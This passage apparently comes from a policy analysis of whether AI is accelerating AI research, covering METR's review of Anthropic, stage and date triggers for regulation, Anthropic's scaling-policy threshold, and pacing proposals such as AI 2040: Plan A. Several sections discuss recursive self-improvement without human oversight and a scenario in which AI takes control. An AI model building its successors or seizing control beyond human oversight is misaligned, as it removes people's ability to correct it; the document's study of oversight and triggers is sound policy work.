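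METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. So Anthropic has at least some of the speed that people expect from automated research without having automated its research.

### How much AI must be helping

If a company as a whole is improving its models twice as fast, AI must be speeding up its researchers by more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this speedup in three steps.

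1. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms alone must supply the extra progress. Algorithms that used to supply half the progress would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as time. If both matter equally and the supply of chips grows as before, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up by using a range of two to three times for algorithms, which gives four to nine times for labor.
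3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess at the total is ten times.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is like giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes. It would help much more than having ten times as many employees, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up from their best internal model at a similar figure, about 12x on average. But they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. Tadepalli's calculation for a 1.7x speed-up in software gave only 2.6 times as much labor, mostly because it left out Cotra's first and third steps.

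Nobody has measured the uplift directly with a good experiment. METR's study of early 2025 found that programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR (2026) later thought AI had probably begun to speed programmers up, but couldn't tell by how much. Some programmers ran several agents at once, so METR had no reliable record of how long each task took.

The uplift is also hard to infer from the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents make researchers more than twice as productive. This argument assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with its conclusion.

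### Reasons to doubt the speed-up

Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before October 2025, so a return to normal could look like an acceleration. The lower estimate of 1.4x, from data on all developers, might seem to support this. METR's two possible explanations for it are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. In the first case, part of the measured acceleration is an illusion.

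Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump and has since returned to its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have been ahead of the trend because it was unusually large, in which case the jump could be temporary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit this explanation. But METR's scores for newer models that Anthropic used internally make it less likely, and Mowshowitz argues that they rule it out.

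Progress has also accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an acceleration in three of four measures of ability, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Reasoning models were in use before October 2025, so they are a poor explanation for a new acceleration after that date, but some other improvement in method could explain part of it.

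The best evidence may be in the parts that Anthropic redacted, which include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR employee who worked on the assessment had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized the redactions.

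The public data make some acceleration likely, but we can't tell from them whether Anthropic's pace rose slightly or almost tripled. Most of the METR team settled on about 2x after seeing non-public evidence. Their estimate deserves some weight, particularly since it surprised people who had expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses another finding, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast at writing correct programs but much less than twice as fast at choosing which programs are worth writing.

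### Thresholds that pass unnoticed

A lab could reach some milestones without anyone knowing. One example is Cotra's adequacy milestone. Testing for it would require removing the lab's researchers, which nobody would do because the lab's progress would nearly stop during the test.

A numerical threshold doesn't always help. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

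METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The measurements were so rough that even someone with all the data couldn't tell a true speed-up of 1.9x from one of 2.1x.

Google DeepMind's public statements in autumn 2026 seem to put it at two different stages. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more computing power and organizational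 investment. At the end of November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major cause of its progress without causing any acceleration. Or Kavukcuoglu may have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean any AI that helps build its successor, which is a much weaker condition than a feedback loop that keeps getting faster. It is also possible that the lab's situation changed in a month, or that only its message did. Outsiders would need the lab's figures for November to tell these explanations apart.

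### Different companies at different stages

Companies would reach the stages at different times even if they all went through them in the same order. The leading labs use their newest models before the public can. METR therefore dated each of Anthropic's internal models from the day most employees could use it, rather than from its release. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the leading labs' public models. Ordinary firms are further behind because they also have to fit AI into their products and habits.

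Suppose a leading lab automates its coding in January 2027 and its research in July. An open-weight developer nine months behind would automate coding in October, after the lab had automated research. An insurer might not automate much of either for years. Each goes through the stages in order, but the coding stage and the research stage overlap in the world as a whole.

AI use varies widely even inside one lab. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Spending is a crude measure, since some of it is surely waste, but two colleagues could honestly give opposite answers about whether AI has transformed their work.

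A forecast that names a stage should also specify who will reach it. A security official worried about criminals needs to know when open-weight models will be able to hack into hospital networks. The date when the first lab has such a model would be too early, though it would give the official advance warning.

### Alternatives to a single ladder

Forecasters can keep the useful parts of a stage scheme without putting every milestone in a single sequence. They can use a *partial order*, which states which milestones must come before which others and leaves the rest open. For example, the AI Futures Project uses five milestones. Apart from the exceptions discussed earlier, their order is fixed except that a superintelligent AI researcher and a top-expert-dominating AI could arrive in either order. These constraints leave two of the 120 possible orders, so a forecaster can rule out the other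 118 without claiming to know which of the two will happen.

Another option is to use several parallel tracks, as Cotra does by applying the same three thresholds to AI research and to AI production. The thresholds on each track come in a fixed order, but either track can get ahead of the other. The six milestones can therefore arrive in 20 different orders, compared with 720 if no order were fixed. AI then has a position on each track, such as "near adequacy in research and far from it in production", rather than a single overall stage.

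Tracks suit the present situation because they can describe uneven ability without averaging it away. For example, OpenAI could publish a success rate for each phase of research. The risk is that tracks multiply until hardly anyone can use them to plan, as would happen with a scheme of fifty, even though it would describe AI accurately.

Forecasters can also drop stages and track a continuous measure, such as uplift, the share of tasks that AI has automated, or the output that would be lost if people were removed, which is the basis for Cotra's thresholds. They then don't have to choose a cutoff, such as the 25% that Cotra once used and called pretty arbitrary. The choice matters because, as Cotra warns, when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

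A continuous measure still needs a precise definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a 4x speed-up as one where a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who got four hours of work done in every hour without tiring. Anthropic's April survey gave a figure of 4x, but Redwood Research doubts that AI was helping that much by this definition. Someone who felt four times faster while coding might be no faster in meetings or at interpreting results.

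Equal steps along a continuous scale can also have very unequal effects. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

| Share of work that AI does | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x |
| 50% | 2x |
| 90% | 10x |
| 99% | 100x |
| 100% | No limit from human labor |

Going from 90% to 99% adds 90 to the speedup, compared with less than one for going from 25% to 50%. In practice, chips and experiments would limit the speedup well before it reached the values at the end of the table. The calculation is still a reason to keep at least one milestone near the top of the scale, because a chart that rises steadily from 90% to 100% would hide the most important change.

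### Whether self-improvement has begun

The idea of recursive self-improvement can be useful even if its start is blurred because, as Mowshowitz argues, it can still clearly have begun. Children also become adults gradually, but a toddler and a forty-year-old are at different stages of life.

The reply works best when people separate the different meanings of "self-improvement". AI clearly helps to build its successors, since it writes most of the code at leading labs. METR's report is evidence that this help has also sped up progress at Anthropic, although the size of the effect is uncertain. It is not known whether the speedup now compounds, with each generation of AI shortening the wait for the next. Nobody has reported the most extreme form, in which AI improves itself with no people involved.

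Someone can say that self-improvement has begun in the first sense without believing anything about the last. Much of the argument about whether it has started comes from confusing these senses. OpenAI says it is making progress toward recursive self-improvement but doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. DeepMind's two statements would have been easier to compare if DeepMind had specified in each how strong a form of self-improvement it meant.

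When a milestone has no sharp start, a forecaster can give two dates for it, the last on which it has clearly not happened and the first on which it clearly has. For example, people might agree in advance that a self-sustaining acceleration has clearly happened once progress has sped up through three successive generations of models without faster growth in staff or chips. Between the two dates, whether the acceleration has begun depends mostly on how people define it, so it is more useful to ask how fast progress is changing.

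### When stages are still useful

The time between those two dates is the width of the blur, and it matters only relative to the gap before the next milestone. If two milestones each have a one-year blur and are six months apart, careful observers could disagree about which came first. If they are ten years apart, the blur makes little difference.

A stage scheme also needs observable milestones and a reason to expect them in a particular order. Three of the sequences discussed so far differ considerably in how well they meet these requirements.

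| Sequence | Can people observe the milestones? | What puts them in order? | Is the gap longer than the blur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, then superhuman AI researcher | Partly, and mostly inside labs | Definition | Probably not, on recent forecasts |
| Parity in AI research, then in AI production | Only indirectly | Cause, and it could fail | Perhaps, since Cotra's April medians were over two years apart |
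| An ability exists, then companies deploy it widely | Yes, except for secret models | Necessity | Usually, by years |

An automated coder will almost certainly come before an automated AI researcher, but outsiders may learn very little from that order in 2027. If the two are only a few months apart, a lab could reach both before anyone has confirmed that it reached the first. People who need time to react would do better to treat the two stages as one and prepare for the automated researcher. AI systems also gain abilities before they are deployed. This order is less surprising but more useful to a hospital or a school, which has years between the two stages to act.

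## Planning and regulating by date or by stage

A *trigger* is a date or an observed threshold that sets off a planned action or a legal duty. A hospital could start retraining its radiographers in January 2028, or wait until AI reads scans as well as they do. People who write laws and safety plans for AI have the same choice, though acting too late may do more harm in their case.

### What a date provides

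The European Union's AI Act uses dates. Companies that supply or use high-risk AI will have to manage its risks, keep records and let people oversee it. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for AI used for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. It postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

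A company that makes software for sorting job applications can count back from December 2027 and decide when to hire auditors. To enforce the duties, regulators only have to show that the date has passed and that the law covers this kind of software, and they don't have to prove anything about the state of AI.

But the date stays the same whatever AI can do by then. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a lab's researchers in 2027, so the duties may take effect in circumstances that legislators didn't anticipate. A fixed date is tolerable for hiring software, because the software can do harm only once employers use it, and adoption usually takes years. It works much less well for a danger that could arise inside a lab within months of a breakthrough.

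Dates are also less certain than they look. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. Companies that had counted on a delay did better than those that had spent money early to prepare on time, and some will probably count on another delay in 2027.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The best-known stage trigger for AI research is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls a voluntary framework. The first version, from 2023, defined levels of ability and the safeguards required at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

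In 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, one for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that dramatically accelerated progress. In February 2026 it judged that its newest model had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it rewrote the whole policy that set these thresholds.

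The new text described the acceleration threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity raises the overall pace by only about a quarter if algorithms account for half of all progress.

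Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects AI's overall abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

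On November 2, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, the company was still assessing the data and had not yet judged any current model to exceed the threshold. Four days later, after reading METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra concluded that the company appeared to have crossed it already.

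On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing again to say it had determined that it met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the assessment covers one released model, while the filing concerns the company's future progress.

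### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the data, decides whether it has met the threshold and can change the wording. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Its incentives also conflict, because a company selling shares may be glad to announce that AI is speeding up its research but reluctant to announce anything that would oblige it to slow down.

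Since April, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. METR's assessment is another outside check, though Anthropic's redactions mean other people have to trust its judgment.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's measurement doesn't quite match the policy's wording. METR's baseline included a slow period, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure is only a 1.8-fold increase under the policy. These details matter less once the company can rely on its expectations, as it did on November 10. A trigger based on expectations can take effect before the danger arrives, but outsiders will find it even harder to check.

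Meeting the threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once would have, because the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Critics cited that decision in a November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic can still pause if it chooses. 杨 reports, however, that Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and that it may add protections for human control to the policy.

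### Lines around self-improvement

Regulators could look at what a lab lets its AI do instead of measuring the pace of research. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to draw lines on that basis. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to find thresholds people can act on and to work out how to monitor these systems and escalate concerns about them. The institute sees broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

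Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese commentary from July, offers a more specific scheme with five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal | Isolate it and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes to the system's structure | Limit its resources and require outside tests |
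| 4 | Does most of the research | Require a special license and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself in a complete loop | Ban unsupervised development and evaluate every experiment internationally |

The commentary also proposes that no single system should control the whole loop of changing an AI and evaluating the result. This is a better legal test than a doubling of progress, because an inspector could check it from a lab's permissions and logs without estimating how fast the research would have gone with no AI. Level 4 is harder to apply, because people would have to agree on what counts as "most". Claude writes most of Anthropic's code but leads only about a quarter of its research, so a regulator could decide either that the company has reached Level 4 or that it hasn't.

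### The lead-time condition

A stage trigger helps only if enough time remains after it goes off. Let G be the gap between the trigger and the dangerous stage, D the time people take to detect that the trigger has gone off, and R the time they take to respond. The plan works only if

G > D + R.

Suppose the gap is 12 months, detection takes three and the response takes six. That leaves three months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the gap shrinks to six months, but committees and courts work no faster, so the response finishes three months too late. A speed-up of a third would use up all the spare time.

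| Situation | Gap | Detection | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months to spare |
| Progress twice as fast | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months late |
| Twice as fast, response prepared in advance | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month to spare |
| Twice as fast, trigger set 4 months earlier | 10 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1 month to spare |

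Setting the trigger earlier makes false alarms more likely. Preparing the response in advance usually has fewer drawbacks. Legislators can pass a law that takes effect only when a regulator declares the threshold met, and engineers can install monitoring equipment before anyone needs it.

Detection is slow in practice. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, in which case almost four months passed before the company announced a determination. Legislation is even slower. The EU took about eight months to pass its amendment, which mostly gave companies more time.

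The gap could be short. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A government that started work on November 10, 2026 and needed eight months would finish in July 2027, with at most four months to spare on that extrapolation. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, published on November 30, says more generally that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. It also notes progress could slow down.

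Planners don't know the gap in advance, so they should judge a plan by how likely it is to work, not by whether it would work for the average gap. If a plan needs nine months and the gap is equally likely to be 6, 12 or 24 months, the plan has a one-in-three chance of failing, even though the average gap is 14 months.

### Limits on the pace

Governments and labs could also try to lengthen the gap. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise the limits over time. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

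Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A lower score is better. Labs can compute perplexity easily, and it changes smoothly as models improve, so a limit could be set at almost any score.

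Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. A lab at its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its agents more powerful through the kind of training that worries Christiano.

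Perplexity is also a poor measure of how AI compares with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat people at guessing the next word. That was years before AI could do most of a programmer's job. Kaplan's objections to this measure seem right, but the requirement to show safeguards before going further would work with a better one. That requirement resembles the promise Anthropic made for itself in 2023, but it would apply to every lab at once.

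### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for controlling the pace is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains that the two countries would verify a ban on intelligence explosions. AI would keep improving until it reached top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s, and the countries would hold it there for years while researchers worked on alignment. Labs would publish how they train their models, which would help safety researchers and let rivals catch up. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare to one another, and monitoring would add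 an estimated 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one.

Life would still feel fast during the pause. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The countries limit computing power to cap growth at one doubling a year, and they pay everyone a dividend.

A pause can shorten the next gap, because chips accumulate during the pause. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed, countries would race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times as many chips for experiments would make software improve about 2.8 times as fast, so a 12-month gap would shrink to about four months. If the deal breaks down, the plan therefore requires countries to destroy the data centers built since it began, but a government entering a race seems unlikely to do this.

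The authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. One commenter on the announcement thought the scenario assumed too easily that politicians would come to see AI as a race with China by 2028, and that it overlooked the chance that the American government would take over the AI companies.

In one published critique, a consultant whom the group had paid to look for weaknesses argued that the scenario does not clearly separate what its authors want from what they consider achievable, and pays too little attention to domestic politics. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and AI takes control in 2040. The consultant thought this was far too quick for most people to understand and consent to, and advised removing every date after the deal, because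 the pace should depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress in safety research and how citizens vote.

That advice seems right, and it fits the plan better than the plan's own title does. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the end of the pause depends on reaching a stage rather than a date. Readers who remember only "2040" will probably think the plan is to hand over control by that year, just as many people took 2027 for a firm prediction.

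### Plans for each phase

People can also plan by broad phases. In 2023 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris divided the path to advanced AI into an *early game*, a *midgame* and an *endgame*. In the early game, interest in AI is not yet mainstream. In the midgame it is mainstream, but AGI is not yet imminent. The endgame begins when AI companies see themselves as building models that will soon be transformative and could take over. Shlegeris thought the early game had ended within the previous year.

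A reader objected that these phases mostly describe people's beliefs about AI, which can be wrong. Shlegeris replied that he cared about the reality but expected beliefs to match it fairly well. Beliefs are at least quick to detect, since anyone can read what companies say. The endgame has probably begun by this definition, because leading labs now discuss recursive self-improvement as a near-term business plan and call for limits on it. But the definition will date the endgame too late if companies are slow to recognize the danger.

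RAND's review divides plans by subject. Sarma and colleagues recommend a different kind of trigger for each:

- *Security measures* should respond to what AI has shown it can do, even before anyone sells it. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.
- *Support for research and industry* should continue whatever the forecasts, because training people and building infrastructure take years.
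- *Help for workers* can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the systems that deliver it beforehand.

This is sensible because the gaps differ widely. Economic statistics that lag by several months are good enough for planning retraining courses but useless for stopping a cyberattack. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AI automated much office work at once, even retraining might fail, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

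They also suggest signs that should make planners reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far off. One is AI that completes multi-week software projects on its own. Greenblatt's tests in spring 2026 suggest that AI could already do this for large projects with easily checked results. Another is the automation of more than half of AI research, which is closer to the stage that Anthropic and METR are trying to measure.

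Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against letting such signs trigger policy responses automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other notable thresholds without any dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. But officials who have committed to nothing in advance must first debate what to do, which lengthens R. A reasonable compromise is to make minor, reversible steps automatic, such as more frequent reporting or access for inspectors, and leave major ones to judgment.

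### When to combine a date with a stage

The European Commission's original proposal for the EU amendment, from November 2025, combined both kinds of trigger. The high-risk duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with two fixed dates as the latest possible start. The final version kept those dates and dropped the readiness condition.

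Combining a date with a stage works best when people can observe the stage but might miss it or have reason to hide it. A law could require labs to get a license for automated research once AI leads half of it, or in January 2029, whichever comes first. The duty would start early if AI reached that threshold in 2027, and labs that disguised their progress could avoid it only until 2029. The drawback is that the duty would begin in 2029 even if AI had stalled.

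Permission to do something dangerous is safer if it waits for both the date and the stage. Countries ending a pause like the one in Plan A could require both convincing evidence of safety and a minimum period for outsiders to examine it. A lab under commercial pressure would then gain little by rushing out a weak safety case.

Dates can also make stages easier to detect. A regulator could require every leading lab to report its research speed-up each quarter, with independent checks, and treat a missing report as proof that the lab had crossed the threshold. Labs would then have a reason to report, and nobody would wait more than three months for the next measurement. If the time left after the threshold may be too short for any response, this does not help, and people have to act before the threshold is crossed.
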